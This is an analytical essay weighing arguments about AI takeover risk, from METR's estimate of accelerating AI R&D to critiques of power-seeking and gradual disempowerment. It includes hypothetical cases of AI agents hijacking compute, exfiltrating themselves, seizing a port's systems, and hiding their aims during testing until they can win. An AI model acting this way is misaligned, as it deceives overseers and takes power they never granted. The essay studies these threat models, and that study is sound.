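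METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the effect at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Its researchers spent eleven weeks studying internal data on model performance, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for "well-specified tasks", which a program or another model can grade.

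The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Overall, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

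METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration in AI development, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. METR also found no bottlenecks holding progress back, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

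Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, so there is no particular reason to think the redactions reversed them. But readers can't check the reasons for expecting progress to keep speeding up, and those reasons matter most for Soares's argument.

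Still, a doubling surprised people who follow this closely. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### Compute, experiments and harder problems

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the rate of capability progress implies a much larger change in researchers' work. Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, doubling the total from two units to four requires algorithms to contribute three, triple what they did before. If algorithms had contributed two units and compute one, algorithms would have to contribute five, or two and a half times as much.

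Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiment compute)

With a fixed amount of experiment compute, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress speeds up two to three times, which implies four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to very roughly ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

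These figures can support opposite conclusions. A tenfold gain in labour is very large, and it could compound if better models increase it further. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But in the same model, ten times the labour has only doubled overall progress. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) describes the same problem in practice. A team with AI can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but it still has to wait for cluster time, power and clean data.

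Experiment compute may already explain much of what METR saw. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Progress speeds up by about 3.5 times if labour alone rises tenfold, and by ten times if compute rises tenfold too. When Tadepalli counts the extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out this lower share, because the compute that companies use for experiments is a different input.

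If he is right, the feedback loop is easier to slow down. A company can copy an AI researcher as often as it likes, but each copy needs chips to run its experiments, and chips require factories and electricity. Governments could also limit the compute that companies use for research, a policy that Tadepalli's argument favours. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Compute can limit progress in the long run and still allow very fast progress for a year or two.

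The real world could slow things down further. METR's estimate may not apply to "messy" tasks whose results are hard to grade, and taking power from people would involve many such tasks. Carlsmith also expects long delays between the development of an AI system and its large-scale use, as there were with electricity and self-driving cars. Those delays protect people much less from a system that has escaped than from one that needs permission to act.

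Soares's conclusion doesn't depend on a research feedback loop. He told Carlsmith that by the time AI contributes significantly to AI progress, the world is already "squarely in the endgame", and that the feedback might determine whether the endgame lasts three months or three years. By that standard, the endgame had probably begun by late 2026. Soares thinks survival depends more on how well prepared people are when it begins than on how long it lasts. The length matters much more to Carlsmith, who expects to learn a lot from years of work with systems that are already strategically aware.

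The speed of the rise also matters for the narrow band, because a slow enough rise would leave time for a warning even if the band is narrow. Suppose the band is two years wide at the old pace of progress, and AI systems inside it cause an average of one large but survivable disaster a year. If these disasters strike independently at a constant rate, the chance of at least one before AI leaves the band is about 86%. At twice the pace, AI crosses the band in a year and the chance falls to 63%. At eight times the pace it is 22%, and if the crossing takes a weekend it is about half of one percent. METR's doubling would therefore reduce people's chances to learn from a disaster, but Soares's near-certainty requires much faster progress than that, a much narrower band, or systems that avoid causing any visible disaster until they can win.

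## The case that power-seeking will stay limited, fail or be reversed

Soares thinks almost no AI system will be strong enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but too weak to defeat everyone. Others expect nearly all dangerous systems to fall within that range. They think misaligned power-seeking could become a familiar and expensive problem, like organized crime or computer viruses, without ever coming close to ending human control.

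There are three separate claims here, and any of them could be true without the other two:

- Most power-seeking is limited. Suppose a laboratory tells an AI agent to finish a climate simulation by Friday. The agent breaks into another department's account to get more computing power, finishes the simulation and stops. It took power that nobody meant it to have, but it had no use for any more.
- Most attempts fail. An AI system that trades bonds for a bank tries to copy itself to a server abroad. The bank's security software notices a very large file leaving the network and blocks it, and the bank goes back to its old trading software on Monday.
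- Most gains are reversible. An AI system that schedules ships at a large port locks out the managers and diverts the port's income to itself for three weeks. The government cuts the port's internet connection, courts freeze the accounts, and dockworkers use radios and paper until engineers have rebuilt the system. The port loses billions of dollars, but the AI keeps nothing.

Premise 5 already assumes that AI systems have done roughly $1 trillion of damage. If every system were as easily satisfied as the climate agent, premise 4 would probably be false and the question of premise 5 would not arise. So a sceptic who cites AI systems' limited aims as a reason to lower the probability of both premises may be counting the same reason twice. The claims that power-seeking will fail or be reversed bear more directly on premise 5, because they can still be true after that much damage.

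In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, grades such cases by severity and persistence, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. The climate agent would be a deviation, and a much worse version of the port case might be a bounded loss of control. Premise 5 requires strict loss of control. But Apollo expects society to become more vulnerable to the worse kinds over time unless people restrict where AI systems work and what they are allowed to do.

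### Misaligned agents that society already handles

Aschenbrenner compares misaligned AI with China and Amazon. The comparison relies on his view of society as a collection of "depraved agents", from individuals to whole nations, that keep each other in check by competing. China has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, but its rivals still contain it, and society more or less manages to direct Amazon towards humanity's overall objectives.

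These examples are good evidence that an agent can be powerful, misaligned and unable to take over. But China and Amazon both depend on people, who can leak plans, refuse orders or leave. Neither can double its workforce in an afternoon by copying it. Aschenbrenner accepts that the comparison has limits, writing that "we are doomed" if someone in a garage could suddenly build an advanced APS system in a world like today's.

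Carlsmith agrees that anyone who predicts a takeover by a single AI should explain why no person or institution has ever managed one. He answers that advanced AI would make technology much more powerful and technological change much faster, so a realistic lead might be worth far more than past leads were. He also points to a long-run tendency for power to centralize. And AI systems could hold each other in check without leaving people any power, as in his example of the click-maximizers.

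Aschenbrenner also expects other AI to be widespread before the first APS systems arrive. He thinks long-range strategic planning is much harder to build than a human-level language model, so people would have time to gain experience with systems that were very capable but not very dangerous. Some of these could defend computer networks or counter disinformation. If a rogue system then scared everyone badly enough, governments could ban similar systems and cut off the rogue system's computing power, while researchers used the less dangerous systems to work on alignment.

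That order of events now looks doubtful. In a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith judged that existing AI agents already met many of the conditions for dangerous planning. The gap between useful language models and strategic agents may have been much shorter than Aschenbrenner expected in 2021, which would leave less time to build defences with language models, the safer of the two.

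### Are societies too cautious to lose control?

Aschenbrenner thinks modern societies are far too risk-averse about new technology and would take extraordinary steps to shut down AI systems that went wrong. His best examples come from the Covid-19 pandemic. American regulators halted the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a dangerous variant was spreading. In 2020, no country ran a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, although he thinks such trials could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more.

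In the second example, a country that vaccinated its population six months early would have gained a huge advantage over its rivals, but none took the risk. This is a counterexample to the argument, often made by people who worry about AI, that someone will always take a risk if the competitive reward is large enough.

But not every country waited for the usual evidence. Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before it had finished large trials. Vaccines also needed approval from regulators whose job was to reject unsafe products. Carlsmith replies that humanity has been less careful elsewhere, for example with gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Societies that were slow to approve vaccines were also slow to contain the virus, so a society that is cautious about a new product may not respond quickly to a threat that spreads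 by itself.

Aschenbrenner says that a very sudden rise in capability, or long-term deception by many systems at once, would undermine his case. He finds such deception hard to believe, because the systems would have to look harmless during training, testing and then years of real use, while people gradually gave them control of more and more. Rival countries would have to trust them too, since an army outside the systems' control could stop a takeover.

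This story requires a lot, but it assumes that AI systems are given most of their power. Carlsmith expects them to take much of it, for example by hacking or persuading a company to work for them. A system that steals its computing power doesn't need to spend ten years earning people's trust first.

### How much power does intelligence bring?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader defence of human control in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. They argue that organizations usually adopt new technology slowly, and would trust an AI system with important work only after it had proved reliable at less important work. A system that followed its instructions in an absurdly literal way would fail long before anyone let it run a power grid. People can also audit systems, monitor them and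 restrict their access, as they do with other dangerous technology.

This argument is strong if the power-seeking AI is clumsy, but weaker if the AI understands the test and does the small jobs properly to get the large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on during development and deployment. They may be right, but then the conclusion depends on how well engineers solve that problem, and slow adoption only gives them more time to work on it.

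Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, questions how much of an advantage intelligence gives. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she argues that most of what people can do depends on knowledge that earlier generations built up and shared, so individual cleverness doesn't explain how humans came to dominate other animals. An AI much cleverer than any one person would therefore not have the advantage over humanity that a person has over a chimpanzee. It would also face people equipped with other machines, and some tasks leave little room to improve on what people already do.

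Grace's point weakens the inference that AI systems cleverer than us would be able to defeat us. But AI systems can learn from the same shared knowledge that we do, and thousands of copies can divide up a task and pass on what they find. So her argument gives more reason to think that a single brilliant AI system would struggle than that a large population of them would.

She also gives an example of a goal that doesn't call for total power. She would like some good romance in her life but doubts that taking over the universe is the best way to get it.

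### How much power must an AI want?

The standard reason to expect AI systems to seek power is the instrumental convergence thesis, which says roughly that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad shows that this can mean three quite different things:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to succeed.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
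- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is easy to defend. But Thorstad thinks that the argument for existential risk depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and that the leading arguments don't establish it. An agent usually has several goals, and it may refuse to sacrifice the others for more power.

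A misaligned AI would not necessarily try to disempower people. An AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no reason to overthrow anyone. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that might be bad enough to motivate disempowerment. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In "rapid swamping", an AI may give that harm a lot of weight, but it values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm. For example, an AI might consider disempowering people as bad as losing a billion paperclips, but be able to make a trillion by doing so.

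Simple AI systems have learned the wrong goals. One agent trained to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad thinks systems with a broad understanding of human values are much less likely to make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understood the problem, but weaker evidence about what a powerful agent would do, because, as Thorstad notes, a system that planned to disempower people would have no reason to tell them.

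Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal result of having goals. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues from 2021. They define the power of a state, *s*, as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can expect to collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and γ measures the agent's patience. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. A state is therefore powerful if an agent could do well from there with any of many possible goals.

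According to the theorem, states that lead to more options give an agent more power under most ways of assigning rewards, in a particular sense of "most". A simpler example has the same logic. Suppose an agent has to choose one of three states to stay in forever, and one of them is shutdown. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to the states. Shutdown gets the highest value in two of them, and the agent would avoid it in the other four.

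Thorstad responds by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like count sheep. Suppose Dreamland has ten states and two states remain outside it. If we assign twelve different values to these states in every possible order, the highest value falls in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. A sophisticated agent would presumably see that all the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. But then we can infer very little about the agent's choice from the number of states, and the argument that it would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

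We also can't predict which goals training will produce by counting the possible ones. Thorstad, for example, would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. The fact that there are many more ways to harm her than to help her doesn't mean he has this preference by luck.

Thorstad argues convincingly that these arguments don't prove Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. That doesn't show that AI systems will have limited aims, and he doesn't claim it does. He is also arguing mainly against Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. If premise 4 is true, some AI systems have already done people enormous harm by seeking power, so at least some of them are worse than the green-tea drinker's machine, though they might still aim for much less than everything.

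### When a bid for power is worth the risk

Carlsmith's 2025 essay deals with the same gap, though it came out more than a year before Thorstad's paper and so isn't a reply to it. He says he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. An AI that has some reason to seek power will do so only if that is better, by its own standards, than its best alternative.

He imagines an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of success, and even if she succeeds she will have to move abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money under those conditions, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how happy she is with her job. We can write this as a condition for going through with it:

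*p* × (*G* − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × *F* > *N*

Here *p* is the chance of success, *G* is the value of the prize, *c* is how much she minds what she has to do to get it, *F* is the value of failing and *N* is the value of her normal life. Carlsmith gives no values for most of these, so this example assumes that *G* is 80, *c* is 10, *F* is 0 and *N* is 60. With *p* at 50%, the theft is worth 35 to her, so she stays honest. If she were certain to succeed, it would be worth 70, and she would steal the money. But if she minded stealing more, with *c* at 25, it would be worth only 55, and she would stay honest even though nobody could catch her.

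She might also do something smaller, such as padding her expenses. Suppose this is worth 63 if it works, which is 95% likely, and 40 if it doesn't, and that she doesn't mind doing it. Its expected value is about 62, slightly more than that of an honest life. An AI system in a similar position might take some extra computing time without permission and never try anything bigger, either because it doubts it would succeed or because it doesn't want much more than it has.

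An AI that has to finish some code in the next ten minutes can't use power that would take a month to acquire. Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want done are so short that even a very capable agent would have little reason to acquire power on a large scale. Other tasks take longer, such as helping a company grow over five years. A system might also end up with a very long-term goal that nobody intended, for instance if it learned to avoid harm and applied this to harm in the far future.

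These considerations matter much less if an AI can take over very easily and in many ways. It would almost certainly succeed, so *p* is close to 1. If it dislikes some methods, it can probably find another that it doesn't mind, so *c* is close to 0. The condition then becomes *G* > *N*, which means the AI only has to slightly prefer a world it controls to the best alternative. Carlsmith thinks much of the classic literature reached its conclusions by assuming an AI in this position.

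This answers only part of Thorstad's objection. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, so a high chance of success doesn't change his mind. An AI that objects to theft or violence might still take over by persuasion or honest business if it has many options. But an AI that thinks it would be terrible for people to lose control of their future will find every way of taking over unattractive, however easy and peaceful. So when takeover is easy, a lot depends on whether the AI objects to human disempowerment itself or only to certain ways of bringing it about.

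When takeover is difficult, people have more ways to stay safe. Carlsmith calls these "motivation control" (shaping what an AI wants) and "option control" (shaping what it is able to do). Societies use both to prevent crime when they teach children that stealing is wrong and lock the shops. Neither has to be perfect if together they make honest behaviour the better choice.

Carlsmith isn't sure that the first superintelligent AI could take over easily. Slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, some of them in the same company, and people could use them to improve security and watch the new one. Competitors' systems would be getting stronger too. But this protection relies on other powerful AI systems, which might also seek power. He therefore expects people to enter what he calls a "global vulnerability condition", in which humanity would keep its power only if its efforts to restrict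 AI systems worked, or if the systems chose not to take the opportunities they had.

Cost-benefit arguments also leave out the possibility that people voluntarily hand over control. Even an AI unwilling to take risks could accept power that people gave it. In the discussion of *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, a commenter who objects to stories of violent or unlawful takeover concedes that the objection doesn't cover this peaceful kind.

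### Why superforecasters doubted it

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions. In 2022, 80 of them joined 89 experts in a tournament on the largest risks to humanity. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later summarized the arguments that the mixed teams wrote.

The teams' doubts about AI catastrophe were mostly practical. Killing everyone would be extremely hard to organize. Millions of people live in remote places, and finding them would take great effort and gain an AI little. People would defend themselves, and AI might improve security as well as threaten it. Some forecasters thought AI systems would look for resources in space instead of fighting over those on Earth. Others expected that people would see the danger in giving AI control of critical systems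 and refuse to do it, or that regulation would keep the risk down.

The tournament asked about extinction, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, and about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Carlsmith's premise 5 doesn't require either. An AI that left remote villages alone could still permanently disempower nearly everyone, so the difficulty of reaching those villages is no reason to doubt the premise. The prediction that people won't give AI control of critical systems is a much better reason to doubt it. But the teams also recorded the opposite prediction, that people would hand over control because doing so would be so much more efficient.

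*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller project in 2023 that looked for the causes of this disagreement. The project brought together eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Some thought that an AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones, or that a long tail of tasks would always require people. They also expected society to respond more adequately than the worried group did.

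The sceptics still thought AI could become powerful enough to threaten human control. The median sceptic saw a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important areas of thinking. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world was 2045 among the worried participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or leave people with very low well-being, compared with 40% among the worried participants.

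So the sceptics disagreed mainly about speed. That supports a low probability for premise 5 by 2070, but much less the claim that people can always contain or reverse AI power-seeking. The assumption of slow change has also become harder to rely on. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before. If that's right, companies and governments have more to keep up with, though it doesn't show that they will change twice as fast themselves.

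Many of the sceptics said they would change their minds if they saw real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative tests was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Waiting for such evidence is reasonable if dangerous abilities become apparent early, but risky otherwise.

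### Failures that add up and systems that wait

Premise 5 may be true even if most power-seeking is limited, unsuccessful or reversible. The premise is about what happens "in aggregate", and "most" leaves room for exceptions.

Carlsmith thinks Aschenbrenner assumes that people will correct every power grab short of a world takeover. Carlsmith suggests that a system that had copied itself across the internet might instead become one more problem the world lives with.

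Suppose that 1,000 misaligned systems gain such a foothold every year, and that people remove 90% of all existing ones at the end of each year. The number left over settles at about 111. But if the number of new footholds doubles every year, about 108,000 systems are left after ten years, even with the same removal rate. How much this matters depends on what those systems can do. A hundred thousand systems with small bank accounts are a nuisance, but if they control companies or help new systems escape, the removal rate may fall below 90%.

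The failed attempts that people see may also be misleading. Some systems may wait until they expect to win, so the early attempts will come disproportionately from systems that are impatient or bad at judging their chances. People could easily defeat many of those systems and still learn little about the ones that waited.

But a system that waits risks being replaced or retrained before it acts. Suppose it has a 5% chance of success today and would have an 80% chance in five years. If it is 90% likely to survive until then with its goals unchanged, waiting gives it a 72% chance of success. But if the developer replaces or retrains half of its systems every year, the system has only about a 3% chance of lasting five years, and waiting gives it a 2.5% chance of success. It would then do better to act now, when people can probably stop it, or to give up. Frequent replacement could therefore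 push some hidden power-seekers to reveal themselves. It wouldn't help much if each new system inherited its predecessor's goals, because the old system could leave the attempt to its successor.

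## The case that humans lose their leverage without being attacked

Companies, governments and other institutions might stop needing people, who might then lose their influence even if every AI system did roughly what its owner asked. Containing rogue AI systems would not prevent this.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest version of this view in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't run without people. A king who wants an army needs healthy young men who will obey him, so he has a reason to keep them fed even if he doesn't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues think we tend to overlook this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

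AI could remove humans' leverage without anyone planning to. If AI does a job better or more cheaply than people, whoever needs the job done has a reason to use it. As institutions depend less on people, they have less reason to serve them, and people's deliberate influence over those institutions weakens too. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end with humanity permanently losing power.

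### Workers, citizens and audiences

Most people get their share of what the economy produces through wages, and employers pay wages because they need the work. If AI did nearly every job better for less money, employers would no longer need most people's work. People would also have less influence as customers, since a boycott by people with no income wouldn't hurt companies. Companies would sell more to each other, and the economy might produce more chips and power stations and less of what people want.

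Some wages might hold up for a long time. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which people build the AI. Workers whom AI can replace earn less than before, but the wages of workers who complement it grow faster than GDP. Wages in jobs specific to other goods grow as fast as GDP. Many people would then still have something to bargain with. But this result depends on AI production still needing human labour, and METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic is a reason to doubt that it will.

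Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lives on income tax has a financial reason to build schools. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak a plan or quietly fail to carry it out. If AI did all of this work, a government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

Culture, too, has always depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. An idea that made its followers stop working or stop having children would tend to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an idea however much it harmed the people who believed it. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) rejects much of the argument but thinks this part is right.

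A loss in one of these areas can cause losses in the others. People without wages have less money for unions, newspapers and political parties. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has a reason to write laws that help them automate more jobs. If popular culture treats human judgement as slow and amateurish, voters may welcome those laws. A remedy can also shift the problem from one area to another. If the state replaces lost wages with a monthly payment, people keep their income but now depend on the state to keep paying it.

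### A country that stops living on wages

The government of a hypothetical democracy of 10 million adults raises $100 billion a year: $60 billion from taxes on wages, $20 billion from sales taxes and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. A month-long general strike would cost it $5 billion in wage taxes alone, or 5% of its annual revenue, and would stop most companies from operating, so ministers have to take workers seriously.

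Fifteen years later, AI does most of the work. The government now raises $250 billion, of which $200 billion comes from companies that run data centres and only $10 billion from wages. It pays every adult $15,000 a year, and because many goods have become very cheap, most people live better than before. But a month-long general strike would now cost the government about $0.8 billion, or 0.3% of its revenue, and the factories would keep running.

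The data-centre companies then ask for more land and electricity, which will make housing and power more expensive for everyone else. A minister wants to refuse. Her AI adviser tells her, truthfully, that the companies could respond by moving a quarter of their business abroad, which would cost the government $50 billion, a third of what it spends on the payments. She agrees, and her successors agree to similar requests. The payment stays at $15,000 while housing and power get 5% more expensive each year, so after 14 years it buys only about half as much of either. When protesters block the roads, the government uses machines to clear them, where human police might have refused to act against a crowd that included their relatives.

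In this scenario, elections still take place on time, and no AI system has disobeyed anyone. Voters could elect a party that promised to seize the data centres, but those data centres also run the hospitals, the food deliveries and the ministry that would have to carry out the seizure.

This outcome isn't inevitable. The companies' threat would be much weaker if other countries charged the same taxes. People would also be in a stronger position if they owned part of the companies, and *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses proposals to give every citizen shares. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI by the token, the small unit of text that a language model processes, and should pass the law while they still have an incentive to.

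Some countries would start from a worse position than the one in this example. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country, such as the United Kingdom, that gets its AI from foreign companies. Much of the profit then goes to owners abroad, and the government may struggle to tax it.

The closest existing cases are rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil. *Token Taxes* describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both governments have spent a lot of oil money on public services and jobs, but their citizens can't vote them out. These two countries support the narrower claim that a state may look after its citizens and still give them little say if it doesn't need their taxes. Norway is a counterexample even to that, since it was already a democracy when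 it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its workers, so it doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that didn't.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described a similar loss of control six years earlier. Trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to make someone richer on paper than to give them more control over resources. A police force that used powerful AI to reduce complaints might end up suppressing them. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into believing that their money was changing the world.

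At first, people would notice these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the job would become too complicated for them, and they would have to give it to AI systems that were themselves pursuing something easy to measure. Christiano, who calls this scenario "going out with a whimper", doubts that there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

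He also describes a "bang", which resembles Carlsmith's case of systems that wait for a better chance to act. During a war or a serious cyberattack, a few systems fail, the disruption makes others fail, and influence-seeking systems stop cooperating. People could then be left with powerful systems they couldn't remove.

Christiano's "bang" scenario involves misaligned power-seeking, so it could make premise 5 true. His "whimper" scenario need not involve it, although he presents both as results of failing to make AI systems do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if each system served its operator well.

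### Giving power away

The philosopher Ben Levinstein, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, wanted it to pay more attention to the possibility that people will give AI systems power voluntarily. Each transfer might be sensible. Suppose a hospital lets an AI choose treatments and more patients survive. Other hospitals copy it, and medical schools train fewer doctors. Thirty years later, no one can check the AI's choices, even though people never decided to give up that ability.

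Competition can also make a voluntary transfer of power hard to refuse, as in Carlsmith's example of the clever chimpanzees. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects a series of such transfers by default, even if developers solve alignment, and doubts that humanity would survive long afterward.

Neither the hospital nor the country with the data centres requires any misaligned power-seeking. People could therefore lose power permanently even though premise 5 was false, and Carlsmith's 5% for his six-premise argument doesn't include that risk. If the chance of gradual disempowerment were 4% in the worlds where his argument fails, for example, the total would be

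0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.088

The 4% is only an illustration.

Losing leverage could also make premise 5 more likely, because AI is harder to switch off when people depend on it. Suppose a government considers a takeover as bad as losing 1,000 units of output. If shutting down a suspicious system would reduce output by one unit, the government should do it whenever the chance of a takeover is above 0.1%. If the same system runs the food supply and shutting it down would reduce output by 200 units, the government should wait until the chance is above 20%. Christiano imagines military leaders who issue an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and then find that their emergency response depends on the same kind of machines.

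Richard Ngo's *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026) defines autonomy roughly as being able to survive and pursue your plans even when others act against you. A town that closes its farms because imported food is cheaper becomes richer but loses some autonomy. The town sees the gain immediately, but it may not notice the loss until someone stops the deliveries.

### Were people ever in control?

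The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?*, calls the paper by Kulveit and colleagues one of the smarter arguments he has seen but is "very far from convinced". He asks when humans were ever in control, and he expects AI to be cheap and widely owned, with plenty of checks and balances. He points out that a single person has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against them, yet societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals. He thinks people would be safe among AI systems too, because those in China and America also seem unlikely to collude.

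The companies in the imagined country don't need to collude, though, just as Carlsmith's click-maximizers didn't. Each company asks for land and power for its own reasons. Cowen's lone individual also has protection that might not last. Employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, so laws and customs that protect people in general also protect those who have nothing to offer. If nearly everyone had nothing to offer, those laws would have much less support.

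His question about control is harder to answer, because nobody chose the industrial revolution and most people have very little influence over their own government. In the comments on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), David Manheim similarly objects that "disempowerment" implies losing some control we have now, which writers on the subject rarely define.

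Some later work addresses definitions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0 to 1, and counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it. But the score doesn't specify whose influence counts or which decisions matter, so two people could score the same society very differently. The problem remains even in a narrow field such as military AI, where *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment.

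So Kulveit and colleagues can't say how much control people have today or how quickly they are losing it. But their argument only requires comparing degrees of influence. For example, workers who can strike have more influence than people who can't, even if neither group controls civilization.

### Would good advice prevent it?

Davidson thinks people would see the danger coming. If developers have solved alignment, presidents and chief executives can ask a truthful superintelligent assistant whether their policies will make them lose power. Only a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies, so few people would need to coordinate. Because the loss would be gradual, they could study it as it happened and use AI to help respond. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or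 a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Kulveit uses "aligned AI" to mean roughly one that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Such an AI might serve an electricity company faithfully without serving the company's customers or even its shareholders. If "aligned" instead means that an AI looks after the long-term interests of the people it affects, gradual disempowerment is much harder to imagine.

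Good advice also doesn't remove a conflict of interest. The minister in the example had an honest adviser and still gave in. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines leaders accepting a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI takes over. A leader who refused might lose to rivals who accepted. Davidson replies that leaders who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain cooperation, and that AI could help them. That seems plausible for two governments and five companies, but much less so for hundreds of companies in twenty countries.

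People might not choose truthful advisers. Davidson, arguing against his own position, describes a market in which AI companies sell flattering systems because customers prefer them. Eventually the companies' own staff have no AI that will tell them the truth. He finds this more convincing than he expected but still doubts it, because an AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects.

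There is some evidence of this preference for flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for cases where the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. The low rate is reassuring about current assistants, though the ratings suggest that a company that trains its AI to please users might increase the problem without meaning to.

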